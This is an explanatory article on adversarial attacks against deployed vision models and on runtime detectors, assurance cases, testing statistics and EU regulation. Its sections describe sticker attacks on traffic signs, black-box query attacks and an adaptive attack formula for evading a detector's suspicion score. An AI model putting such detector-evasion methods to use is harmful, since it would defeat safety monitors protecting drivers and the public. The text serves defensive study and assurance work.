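# Runtime detection and the robustness of deployed vision models

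## How deployed vision models fail and what a runtime detector does

A vision model is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes in an image and outputs a judgement about it, such as which road sign it shows, whether a shape is a pedestrian, or whether a face matches a badge. Cars, aircraft, security cameras and access gates run such models. They do well on images like those they were trained on but can fail badly on others, including deliberately altered images. A runtime detector is a second program that runs beside the model, checks each image as it arrives, and can reject it before the rest of the system acts on the model's output.

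Detectors appeal to engineers mostly because a simple one avoids both the expense of retraining the model and a great deal of extra computation on every image. The better-studied defences require one or the other. It is harder to say whether a detector also gives anyone good reason to trust the model.

### From pixels to a label

A computer represents a photograph as a list of numbers. A colour image 224 pixels on a side (a common input size) has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total, each between 0 and 1 after rescaling. An image classifier, the simplest kind of vision model, multiplies these numbers by weights it learned in training, adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function, and repeats this over many layers. The last layer produces one score per class. A final step, softmax, converts the scores into positive numbers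 that sum to one, which people tend to read as probabilities. The classifier then picks the class with the largest number.

The label depends on which class scores highest. If "stop" scores 9.1 and "yield" scores 6.8, an attacker can change the label to "yield" by raising its score 2.4 points relative to the "stop" score, without making the picture look like a yield sign.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used optimisation to search for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a change that a person could hardly see. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Random noise did far less harm. On handwritten digits, noise strong enough to make the digits almost unreadable still left the classifier right about half the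 time, while tailored changes roughly a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero.

At about the same time, a computer security group reached a similar result by a different method. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues altered inputs along the gradient, the direction in which a small change moves the classifier's score fastest. They made a classifier misclassify a handwritten 3 as a 7. But their main target was a detector, a filter for malicious PDF files, and adding five to ten keywords got almost every malicious file past its simplest version.

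*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the usual explanation for why small changes work. If a score is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average size $m$, then shifting each input by only $\varepsilon$, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, raises the score by $\varepsilon m n$. With the 150,528 inputs above, an invented average weight of 0.01, and a shift of 1/255 (one step on the 256-level scale of an ordinary image file), the rise is about 5.9, more than enough to turn "stop" into "yield". Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically move the score by about 0.015 if all the weights are about equally large.

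Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks behave almost like plain weighted sums, because designers favour near-linear parts that are easy to train. As evidence, they changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading network of the day, by shifting pixel values by about the smallest step in an 8-bit image. Theorists have since studied how general this weakness is. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) reports it in most networks of the type that long dominated computer vision.

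### Attack, corruption and the unfamiliar scene

Deployed vision models can fail even without an attacker. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) lists adversarial attacks alongside noisy or distorted inputs and shifts between training data and real-world data. These problems need separate treatment because they differ in who or what determines the image the model receives.

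In a deliberate attack, somebody chooses the input to cause an error. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) defines an adversarial example as an altered input that changes the model's answer but not a human annotator's. Attackers can also make the change outside the computer, using stickers and shadows on traffic signs, clothing that hides its wearer from a person detector, projected light, or sound, all of which the survey lists as physical attacks.

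Natural corruption has no author. Rain, fog, a dirty lens or heavy image compression degrades the picture without regard to what the model finds difficult. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, expressed the difference from an attack in two formulas. For a classifier $f$, an image $x$ with true label $y$, and corruptions $c$ drawn as often as they occur in life, corruption robustness is an average:

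$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\,P(f(c(x)) = y)\,\big]$$

Adversarial robustness is a minimum over every small change $\delta$ within a limit $b$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\| < b} P(f(x+\delta) = y)$$

A vision model can perform well on average but very badly in the worst case. One test set for measuring average performance covers 15 types of corruption at five severities each.

Newer models still have this problem. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large general-purpose models from OpenAI and Meta on nine everyday image changes and found them generally not robust. A glass-like blur cut the accuracy of one classifier built on such a model by 9.4%. Glass occlusion also caused the largest drop in all 23 open models in *GRAPE-Bench* (2026), a test of video models under 12 corruptions.

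The model's confidence is a poor warning of such failures. In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) trained a small traffic-sign classifier on clear images and tested it in simulated weather. In the heaviest rain it was right 57.9% of the time, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on average. A monitor that flagged only low-confidence predictions would have missed many of those errors.

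An out-of-distribution scene is a picture unlike anything in the training data. The classifier in that experiment could recognise 14 kinds of traffic sign. If it is shown a foreign sign that is not among them, or the logo on the back of a lorry, softmax still assigns the 14 classes probabilities that sum to one, and the classifier picks the most probable class. The prediction is wrong even if the picture is sharp and nobody has tampered with it, because none of the 14 classes is correct. Some scenes are both out-of-distribution and corrupted, such as a downpour heavier than any in the training set.

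Evidence is mixed on whether protection against one of these problems carries over to another. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues also tested a classifier hardened against adversarial examples, and in the heaviest rain it scored 54.0%, slightly below the ordinary one. Hendrycks and Dietterich, however, found that a defence designed for attacks made a model considerably steadier under common perturbations, even though attackers had already beaten that defence. The rain result comes from one small network tested on 32-by-32-pixel images, so it cannot settle much, but it does show that the carry-over can't be taken for granted. The same caution applies to a detector that has been exposed to only one kind of problem.

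### What the attacker may change and know

A claim that a system resists attack means little without a threat model, which specifies the kind of attack. Biggio and colleagues divided the threat model into the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. The goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack).

For digital images, researchers usually describe the attacker's capability by a perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, the largest change the attacker may make. A very common choice is 8/255 in the L∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any single pixel value. On the 0-to-1 scale 8/255 is about 0.031, so the attacker can move a value of 0.500 anywhere between 0.469 and 0.531, and can change every other value in the image by as much at the same time. The L2 norm instead takes the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. Changes with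 the same L2 distance can have very different L∞ distances. Shifting all 150,528 values by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 12, and so does changing a few hundred values by a large amount. Neither norm describes stickers well, because they leave most of the image alone and alter one patch without any limit.

A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients directly, while a black-box attacker can only submit images and see the outputs. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) separates black-box attackers who see the scores from those who see only the final decision. It adds a third route, in which the attacker trains a surrogate model, attacks that, and tries the results on the target. Such attacks often transfer, so keeping a model secret protects it less than one might expect. Szegedy and colleagues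 found that a fair share of their examples fooled networks trained on different images, and Biggio and colleagues did almost as well with a surrogate built from 100 samples as with full knowledge of the target.

A detector adds a further thing to know or not know. A fixed attack aims at the model alone and takes no account of the detector. An adaptive attack aims at both. If $L$ is the classifier's loss (large when it is wrong) and $s$ the detector's suspicion score, an adaptive attacker with white-box access might look for the change $\delta$ that solves

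$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; L(f(x+\delta), y) - \lambda\, s(x+\delta)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much staying unnoticed matters. Access to the model and awareness of the detector are separate questions. Plenty of published tests give the attacker every weight in the classifier and no hint that a detector exists.

Three attack methods turn up again and again:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, moves every pixel value by the full budget in a single step, up or down according to the sign of the gradient.
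- PGD, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps of the same kind and pulls the image back inside the budget after each one; Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that attacks using only gradients would not do much better.
- AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combines four attacks, two of them versions of PGD that choose their own step size.

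Croce and Hein developed AutoAttack because weak attacks make defences look more robust than they are. They ran it on more than 50 models from published papers and, in all cases but one, measured a lower accuracy under attack than the original paper had reported. One of those models had looked robust because its gradients rounded to zero, and PGD needs gradients to find an attack. Dividing the model's scores by a constant, which does not change its decisions, restored the gradients, and the apparent robustness disappeared. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test, not a definitive one. Its objective also has no term for a detector, so in a system that includes one, standard AutoAttack is a fixed attack that does not adapt to the detector.

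### One image, one detector

Suppose a car's camera captures a stop sign with a few odd stickers on it. The classifier labels the sign "speed limit 80" with a softmax value of 0.94. The detector gives the same frame a suspicion score of 0.81, which is above the engineers' threshold of 0.60, so it rejects the frame and the system switches to its fallback. In this car, the fallback is to ignore the classifier's label, use the speed limit from the map, and slow down. If the score had been 0.55, the car would have accepted "speed limit 80" with no further check.

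Detectors compute their scores from different inputs. Some use only the image. Others use the activations inside the classifier, or compare the classifier's outputs on the original image and on a slightly blurred or compressed copy, on the theory that adversarial changes are fragile. Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe a detection network, ADNet, that runs as an independent module, and they count its independence as protection against attacks on the detector itself. That seems optimistic, because an independent network also has gradients, and an attacker who obtains them, or approximates them by training a decent surrogate, can use them in the formula above.

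When a detector rejects a frame, the car still doesn't know what the sign says, so the benefit depends on the fallback. An access gate can call a guard, but an aircraft on final approach can't stop and wait. The detection threshold matters as much as the fallback. Lowering it catches more attacks but also rejects more clean frames, each of which triggers the fallback unnecessarily.

### Counting hits and misses

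The standard measures are easiest to see with numbers. These are invented:

| Images | Total | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |
| Attacked, classifier fooled | 160 | 120 | 40 |
| Attacked, classifier still right | 40 | 38 | 2 |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacked images that the detector flags, here 158 of 200, or 79%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean images it flags by mistake, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. The bypass rate is the share of successful attacks on the classifier that the detector misses, here 40 of 160, or 25%. That is worse than the 21% one would get by subtracting the TPR from 100%, because this detector catches failed attacks more often than successful ones. A paper that reports only the TPR can hide this difference.

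All of these numbers are measured at a single threshold. Plotting TPR against FPR as the threshold varies gives a curve, and the area under it, the AUC, summarizes the detector's performance across all thresholds. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one (ties count half), so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. It is useful for comparing detectors but a poor guide to deployment, because it averages over false-positive rates that no operator would accept. Even at an FPR of 5%, a detector checking 30 clean frames a second from one camera would raise about 5,400 false alarms an hour.

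### The expensive alternatives

Adversarial training teaches a model to classify adversarial examples correctly by including them in its training data. Mądry and colleagues ran seven PGD steps on every batch of training images before each update. These steps account for the extra computation, because each needs its own forward and backward pass through the network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their network correctly classified 87.3% of clean images and 45.8% of images under a 20-step PGD attack with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The same architecture with ordinary training reached 95.2% on clean images.

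The 45.8% is an upper bound on robust accuracy, the share of images a model still gets right when an attacker may alter every one of them within the budget. A stronger attack could lower this estimate but not raise it.

Purification cleans the image before classification and leaves the classifier unchanged. It usually uses a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise step by step. The defence adds some noise to mask the attacker's changes, then uses the model to remove both the noise and the changes. Each step requires running a large network, and every image has to go through these steps.

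Randomized smoothing classifies many copies of an image, each with different random noise added, and returns the most common label. If that label wins by a large enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no change to the image within a certain L2 distance, calculated from the margin, would alter the result. This guarantee is called a certificate, and it has a small, stated chance of being wrong because of sampling error. A useful certificate can take thousands of runs of the classifier for one image.

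An obvious lighter option is a small detector that checks each image quickly, either alone or as a pre-filter that decides which images get the heavier treatment. The invented detector above stops three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, and many operators would welcome that. But its counts come from one batch of attacks, made by someone who may not have known about the detector. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one image like the 40 that got through. An engineer who vouches for the system, in an assurance case or elsewhere, has to account for attacks and scenes that no test set included. A detector can be useful without justifying that kind of trust, which leaves open what would justify it and how much of that justification a detector can provide.

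## What trust in a deployed vision model would require

Engineers who have to justify trust in a dangerous system usually write an assurance case, often called a safety case when the danger is injury or death. It consists of a claim about the system, evidence such as test results, and an argument that the evidence supports the claim. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes how this works for machine learning. Engineers start from the safety requirements of the whole vehicle, work out how each learned component could contribute to an accident, and use that analysis to set requirements for the component. Somebody has to approve the case before deployment, and the developer has to maintain it as long as the system is in use.

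The claim concerns the whole system, of which the model is only one part. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026) treats robustness as a property of a model under a stated threat model, and safety as a property of the whole system in use. On this view, a car with a fragile classifier could still be acceptably safe if another component reliably caught the classifier's errors. Runtime detectors are intended to do this.

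### A short case for a traffic-sign reader

Take the car from the stop-sign example, whose fallback is to use the map's speed limit and slow down. A very short assurance case for it might look like this, with invented figures:

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car adopts a speed limit above the true one at most once per 100,000 signs passed |
| Operating conditions | Public roads in one country, day and night, rain up to a stated intensity, signs in the current national catalogue |
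| Threat model | An attacker may put stickers on signs and may have bought and dismantled the same car, but cannot change the software in other people's cars |
| Argument | The car adopts a wrong limit only if the classifier misreads a sign and the detector accepts the frame, or if the detector rejects the frame and the map is wrong; both are rare enough |
| Evidence | Tests of the classifier, tests of the detector on the classifier's errors, an audit of the map |

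Engineers call the operating conditions the operational design domain. Hodge and colleagues also use a traffic-sign reader to show how a system can leave this domain or fail inside it. A Chinese sign is outside the domain of a car developed for Europe. A rare European sign is inside it, but the model may have seen too few examples to learn it. The model may also fail to learn a sign because of how its developers tuned the training. A detector that only compares new pictures with the training images could easily miss this last problem, because the training set already included pictures of the sign.

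The tolerable failure rate needs a unit, such as frames or signs. A camera that takes 30 frames a second takes 108,000 an hour, so one failure per 100,000 frames would be about one an hour. For a driver who passes 200 signs a day, one failure per 100,000 signs would be one every 500 days, but a million such cars would together adopt 2,000 wrong speed limits a day.

The fallback alone can exceed the error rate that the claim allows. Suppose the detector wrongly rejects 5% of clean signs, and the map's limit is too high at 1 sign in 100. Then the car adopts a wrong limit from the map at 1 sign in 2,000, which is 50 times the rate in the claim, without any attacker or any error by the classifier. Slowing down may make most of these cases harmless, but then the claim has to be about harm, and the engineers need evidence that slowing down prevents it. An attacker might also try to cause a rejection.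 If a sticker can trigger the fallback, anyone who knows where the map is out of date can use one to make the car adopt a wrong limit.

The argument also depends on how far the classifier and the detector fail independently. Write $M$ for "the classifier misreads the sign" and $D$ for "the detector accepts the frame". The rate that matters is

$$P(M \text{ and } D) = P(M)\,\times\,P(D \mid M)$$

where $P(D \mid M)$ is the share of the classifier's errors that the detector misses. Suppose the classifier misreads 1 sign in 1,000, and the detector missed 1 in 100 of the problem images in its own test set. Multiplying the two gives 1 in 100,000, just enough for the claim. But that multiplication assumes that the detector also misses 1 in 100 of the images this classifier gets wrong. If the classifier's errors are mostly on images that the detector finds unremarkable too, the detector could miss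 nearly all of them and leave the failure rate near 1 in 1,000.

The classifier and the detector are likely to fail on the same images somewhat more often than chance would predict, because both take images from the same camera and may have been trained on the same pictures. The invented counts in the earlier table of hits and misses illustrate a small overlap of this kind. The classifier was wrong on 160 of 200 attacked images, and the detector missed 42. If their errors had been independent, about 34 images would have got past both, but 40 did.

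### What 500 clean tests prove

Suppose testers send the car past $n$ signs, picked at random from the operating conditions, and it makes no mistake. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

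If a model passes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. With any higher failure rate, a clean run would happen less than one time in twenty. So 500 clean passes support only the claim that the failure rate is below 0.6%. That doesn't rule out a wrong speed limit every day for a driver who passes 200 signs a day. Supporting a claim of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 signs without a failure. If the model misreads one, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7, and the testers need about 474,000 signs.

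The trials also have to be independent, and video frames aren't. Suppose the 500 passes were 500 frames of only ten signs, 50 frames each, and that the classifier tends to get either all the frames of a sign right or all of them wrong. In effect there were ten trials, and the upper bound is 26%. (The 3/n shortcut would give 30%, as it's crude for small numbers.)

Testing the classifier and the detector separately takes about as many signs as the 300,000 trials needed to test them together, unless the testers manufacture errors. Showing that the classifier errs less than once in 1,000 signs takes 3,000 trials without an error, and showing that the detector misses less than 1 in 100 of those errors takes 300 errors, all caught. At one error per 1,000 signs, the testers have to pass about 300,000 signs to collect 300 natural errors. They can manufacture errors instead, by blurring or altering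 images, but then they need evidence that the detector handles manufactured and natural errors equally well.

All of this assumes that the test signs resemble the signs the car will meet. Hodge and colleagues call this the closed-world assumption, under which the training data, the test data and the data met in use all come from the same distribution. A new sign design, a new camera or a winter harsher than any in the test can violate this assumption. Retraining also changes the classifier, so evidence about the old version doesn't automatically apply to the new one.

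### Why the bound fails against an attacker

The 3/n bound applies to the average failure rate over randomly chosen signs, so it doesn't limit the failure rate on signs an attacker chooses. Suppose there are a million ways to arrange a few stickers on a stop sign, and 1,000 of them fool the classifier and get past the detector. The failure rate over random arrangements is 0.1%. A tester who tries 500 at random has a 61% chance of seeing no failures, and would then correctly report a rate below 0.6%. An attacker who finds one of the 1,000 can use it on every stop sign in town, and if it works reliably from different angles and in different light, the failure rate at those signs is close to 100%.

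Finding such an arrangement isn't necessarily hard. An attacker who owns the same car and tries arrangements at random has a 95% chance of success within about 3,000 tries. Better search methods need fewer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) reports in AI 100-2, its guide to attacks on machine learning, that recent black-box attacks can typically evade a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries. That figure is for classifiers without a detector, but the attacker can run the same kind of search against the classifier and detector together.

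Testers can get a valid bound on an attack method's success rate by running it on randomly chosen signs. If it fails on all 500 signs in a sample, they can say that, with the same computing time, it succeeds on fewer than 0.6% of such signs. The bound doesn't cover other methods, including future ones, and it is of little use if the method was a fixed attack. A certificate removes the need to sample attacks, but only for changes within its perturbation budget, and the usual budgets don't cover stickers.

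The traffic-sign case therefore needs two claims with separate evidence. For ordinary driving, the engineers can state a failure rate and support it with a large random sample. For attacks, they can state which ones the system resisted, or which image changes have been proven not to cause a failure, since a single failure rate for "attacks" has no clear meaning.

### What European law demands

The European Union's AI Act, the main binding text here, imposes duties on providers of systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires these systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which providers may achieve through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. The technical solutions must also include, "where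 appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control adversarial examples and attacks on training data.

A runtime detector clearly belongs among these measures, and its fallback could serve as a fail-safe plan. But Article 15 sets no maximum failure rate, perturbation budget or test that a detector must pass. Providers must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the Article doesn't require them to declare a figure for robustness. The Commission is responsible for encouraging benchmarks and measurement methods. Fraunhofer FOKUS's breakdown of these duties, *Article 15*, lists the thoroughness of robustness testing and the strength of cybersecurity protection among the points that need a judgement in context rather than a yes or no. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

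None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. Lawmakers cited delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Systems on the market before those dates stay exempt until their design changes significantly, and their makers may keep selling new units of the same model. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

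Whether Article 15 applies depends on the kind of product. Annex III includes remote biometric identification, so the maker of a camera system that picks people out of a crowd by their faces will have to meet Article 15 from December 2027. An access gate that only checks one face against one badge falls outside that category. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the official text, shows that the amended Act applies only a handful of articles to products in Section B of Annex I, which include cars and aircraft. Article 15 isn't one of them, so it does not directly bind the maker of the traffic-sign reader.

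The Act's requirements apply to these products through other laws. The Omnibus obliges the Commission to take those requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. It also moved machinery into Section B, and the Commission must add matching requirements to machinery law that apply by 2 August 2028. It won't be clear whether these rules include numerical requirements until they are written.

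Two other changes affect detectors. The new definition of a safety component includes any component whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. A detector that triggers a safe stop reasonably fits this definition, so in some products it may itself count as high-risk AI, and its maker would have to show that it is accurate and robust. The Omnibus also treats a high-risk system as complying with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. This presumption establishes legal compliance but doesn't give engineers a failure rate to use in an assurance case. Tekeste and colleagues argue more broadly that regulation gives no direct technical assurance and works by making organisations check and enforce robustness and safety.

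### What guidance and voluntary standards add

NIST's AI 100-2 is non-binding guidance, but it is the most direct official statement on detection. It says that detecting adversarial examples is about as difficult as building a model that resists them, and notes that researchers bypassed ten detection methods in a single study. Detection is not among the three classes of defence it lists as having proven resilient: adversarial training, randomized smoothing, and formal verification (mathematically proving properties of a network). NIST doesn't present these three as solved problems, since they all trade accuracy for robustness and require extra computation.

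The same guide is more favorable to detectors in its chapter on generative AI, where it discusses programs that screen the inputs and outputs of language models. It says these detectors may provide "supplementary assurance" as one layer of several, but warns that attackers can target them too and that a detector may fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors. Although the passage isn't about vision, the second warning describes the same independence problem as the traffic-sign case.

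Aviation guidance puts more weight on monitoring. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has published two issues of a concept paper on machine learning. The first, *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, covered systems that assist a human. EASA's stated aim was to show applicants early what it might expect and to anticipate future requirements, so the objectives are not yet rules. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) summarises the certification guidance as requiring supervision of environmental conditions during operation and a check that they match the training distribution. For a camera that helps an aircraft land, such a monitor would alert the crew when the fog is thicker than any in the training data, but it would not measure how often the camera misjudges the runway in fog that the training data did include.

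Three voluntary standards for road vehicles address many of the same issues. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a camera or an algorithm isn't good enough for the situation, and leaves cybersecurity threats to other standards. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends vehicle safety engineering to AI components and includes guidance on building an assurance argument for them. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case but sets no minimum performance level. A developer can use a runtime monitor as a safety measure under any of the three, but must propose and justify an acceptable detection rate because none of them specifies one.

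These documents generally set much firmer requirements for monitoring than for proven robustness. This is understandable, because an auditor can check that a monitor exists, while nobody yet knows how to prove that a large vision model resists sticker attacks. But a company could meet most of the detection requirements without knowing how many of its model's errors the detector catches.

### How much credit an unmeasured layer deserves

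Many engineers would say that safety normally works this way. Designers stack several controls because none is perfect, and they expect each to catch some of what the others miss. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) points to spaceflight, aviation and semi-autonomous vehicles, where engineers already use programs that watch a running system and trigger a fallback. The paper mainly argues that testing is limited because writing test cases that represent everything a deployed network might meet would require a model of all those inputs, which it considers as hard as training a network that never fails to generalise. A runtime monitor avoids this problem by checking the inputs that actually arrive. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, likewise describes monitoring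 as an extension of testing, which cannot assess every scenario in advance.

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues accept that the monitor itself needs testing, but they expect this to be easier than testing the network because a monitor gives a yes-or-no answer to a narrower question. That seems right for a monitor that detects fog or blur, since testers can add fog to images and count the alarms. It is less convincing for attacks, where an opponent chooses the test cases, and they note that other researchers dispute the accuracy reported for many detectors of adversarial examples.

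The opposing view is that a layer should get no credit in the case unless its effectiveness has been quantified. Under a similar rule, layer of protection analysis, engineers in the chemical industry may count a safeguard only if it works independently of the cause of the problem and of the other safeguards, and only if its claimed effectiveness can be audited. If the traffic-sign classifier misreads signs at a rate $p$ and the detector misses a share $q$ of those errors, wrong readings get through at the rate $pq$. Without evidence about $q$, the only safe assumption is that $q = 1$, which gives a rate of $p$, the same as with no detector.

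The strict rule gives a company less reason to pay for a detector, even one that would prevent some accidents, because the company gets no credit for it. It can also seem perverse to treat a detector that obviously catches something as if it caught nothing. But the rule still allows a company to install a detector, and only stops it from using the detector to excuse a weaker classifier, which is where an unmeasured layer does the most harm. A detector can also make the car perform worse if it sends 5% of clean signs to an unreliable map.

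The strict rule seems right for the number in the claim, but the layered view is still a good reason to install the detector. How soon the detector can get credit depends on the kind of failure. For ordinary weather and unfamiliar signs, $q$ can be measured. If the detector caught all of 300 errors made by the classifier itself, that would support a value below 1%. For attacks, $q$ depends on the attacker and can be close to 1 for the sign the attacker finally chooses, regardless of its average. A developer could still claim credit against named attacks if the testers built them with the detector in mind.

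Meanwhile, a detector without credit in the safety case can help collect the missing evidence. Its record of rejected frames shows where the operating conditions in the safety case don't match the roads, and Hodge and colleagues want deployed systems to log violations that would invalidate the case. But $q$ can't be estimated from that record, because it contains none of the detector's misses. To estimate those, somebody has to check what the signs really were in a sample of the frames the detector accepted.

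## Benchmark tests against attackers who do not know the detector

A detector's miss rate is easiest to measure on fixed attacks. Testers take a standard set of images, attack the classifier with FGSM, PGD or AutoAttack, and count how many of the altered images the detector flags. Because these attacks aren't designed to evade the detector, the scores are close to a best case for the defender. The tests are still useful for ruling out weak detectors, comparing how much computation detectors need, and identifying which clean images cause false alarms.

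### Comparing an image with a simplified copy

One early cheap detector compares the classifier's outputs for an image and for a simplified copy of it. Xu, Evans and Qi published it as *Feature Squeezing* in 2018. Squeezing an image means storing fewer levels of brightness or smoothing away fine detail. If $p(x)$ is the classifier's list of softmax values for image $x$, and $d(x)$ is the squeezed copy, the suspicion score is

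$$\delta(x) = \lVert p(x) - p(d(x)) \rVert_1$$

The score $\delta$ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists, so it lies between 0 and 2. The detector flags the image if $\delta$ exceeds a threshold.

Suppose an attacker has altered the pixels of a stop-sign image so that the classifier assigns a probability of 0.94 to "speed limit 80", 0.04 to "stop" and 0.02 to everything else. On a blurred copy, the values are 0.15, 0.80 and 0.05. These changes add up to a score of 0.79 + 0.76 + 0.03 = 1.58. For a clean stop sign, blurring might move "stop" from 0.97 to 0.93, "speed limit 80" from 0.01 to 0.03 and the rest from 0.02 to 0.04, for a score of 0.08. Any threshold between the two scores separates the altered image from the clean one.

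The method depends on attacks being more fragile than the objects in the picture. Squeezing 256 brightness levels to 16, for example, leaves only every 17th level. A pixel at level 100 rounds to 102. If an attacker raises it to 108, it still rounds to 102 and the change disappears. A pixel at level 105 also rounds to 102, but if an attacker raises it to 113, it rounds to 119, so squeezing more than doubles the change. Because squeezing removes some changes and enlarges others, it scrambles the attacker's pattern. An attack that needs a precise pattern may then fail, while a red octagon is still recognizable. A sticker would probably survive too, because it covers many neighbouring pixels.

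Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, point out two weaknesses of these detectors. Some perturbations aren't fragile, and coarse squeezing changes the classifier's output on clean images, which causes false alarms. Their detector also compares outputs, but adds a check on what happens inside the classifier.

### Checking the layers against each other

Each layer of a classifier turns the image into a new list of numbers, and the last hidden layer's list determines the class scores. Yun and colleagues trained small networks, using only clean images, to reconstruct the numbers at each of a set of earlier layers from those at the last hidden layer. An attacked stop sign may produce numbers typical of a speed-limit sign at the last hidden layer but unusual for one at earlier layers. The reconstruction will then be badly wrong at one or two of those earlier layers.

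The recovery test combines the size of these errors with how unevenly they fall. With $K$ recovered layers and squared errors $e_1, \dots, e_K$, the score is

$$RT = \big(\log K - H(\mathrm{softmax}(e))\big)\,\log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k e_k\Big)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, which is largest when all the errors are equal. The bracket is zero in that case and grows as the error concentrates in a few layers. With four layers, errors of 3.0, 3.2, 2.9 and 3.1 give a score of about 0.007, while errors of 3, 3, 9 and 3 give about 2.0.

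The recovery test can't check the final step from the last hidden layer to the class scores, because no later layer exists to reconstruct them from. The logit test covers that step (logits are the class scores before softmax). It uses between one and six small image transformations, which Yun and colleagues tuned on clean images so that the features inside the network change while the output stays stable. For each transformation the detector measures the output change $\Delta\ell$ and the average feature change $\Delta z$, both as squared distances. Leaving out small constants that prevent division by zero, the score is the average over the transformations of

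$$\log\big(H(p)\,\Delta \ell\big) - \log \Delta z$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the classifier's original output. The score is high when a small change in the features causes a large change in the output. If the transformation lowers the winning class from 1 to 0.95 and one other class takes the difference, $\Delta\ell$ is 0.005. If it lowers the winning class to 0.30, $\Delta\ell$ is 0.98, and the score rises by about 5.3 if nothing else differs. Yun and colleagues prove that $\Delta\ell$ is at least 0.5 whenever the transformation changes the predicted class.

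To combine the two scores, the detector ranks each one against the scores of clean images, converts the rank to the matching value on a bell curve, squares both values and adds them. An image at the 99th percentile on the recovery test and the 90th on the logit test gets 2.33² + 1.28², or about 7.0. The average clean image gets about 2. If the two tests were independent on clean images, the threshold would be 6.0 for a 5% false-positive rate and 9.2 for 1%, so the detector would reject this image at the 5% setting and accept it at the 1% setting. Squaring also makes an unusually low score count as suspicious.

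### The measurement behind the detector

The detector's design comes from an experiment in which Yun and colleagues compared each clean image with an altered copy and measured how much the two differed at every layer, correcting for the layer's size. The amplification at a layer is the difference there divided by the difference at the layer before. For example, if the differences at four successive layers are 0.010, 0.012, 0.011 and 0.250, the amplifications are 1.2, 0.9 and 22.7, and the largest makes up 91% of their total.

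They did this for four networks on three data sets. For each pair of neighbouring layers, they set the bound on normal amplification at the mean plus three standard deviations over random crops, mirror images and random noise. At least one amplification exceeded its bound in 87.5% of attacked image pairs and 3.6% of benign ones. In the attacked image pairs, the largest amplification averaged 70% of the total.

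The gap between 87.5% and 3.6% is large, but neither number is a detection rate, because the measurement needs the clean original, which a deployed detector never has. The benign figure of 3.6% is low partly because the bounds come from the same three kinds of change. The attacked figure of 87.5% varies a good deal, and one network exceeded its bounds in only 58% of pairs under one attack.

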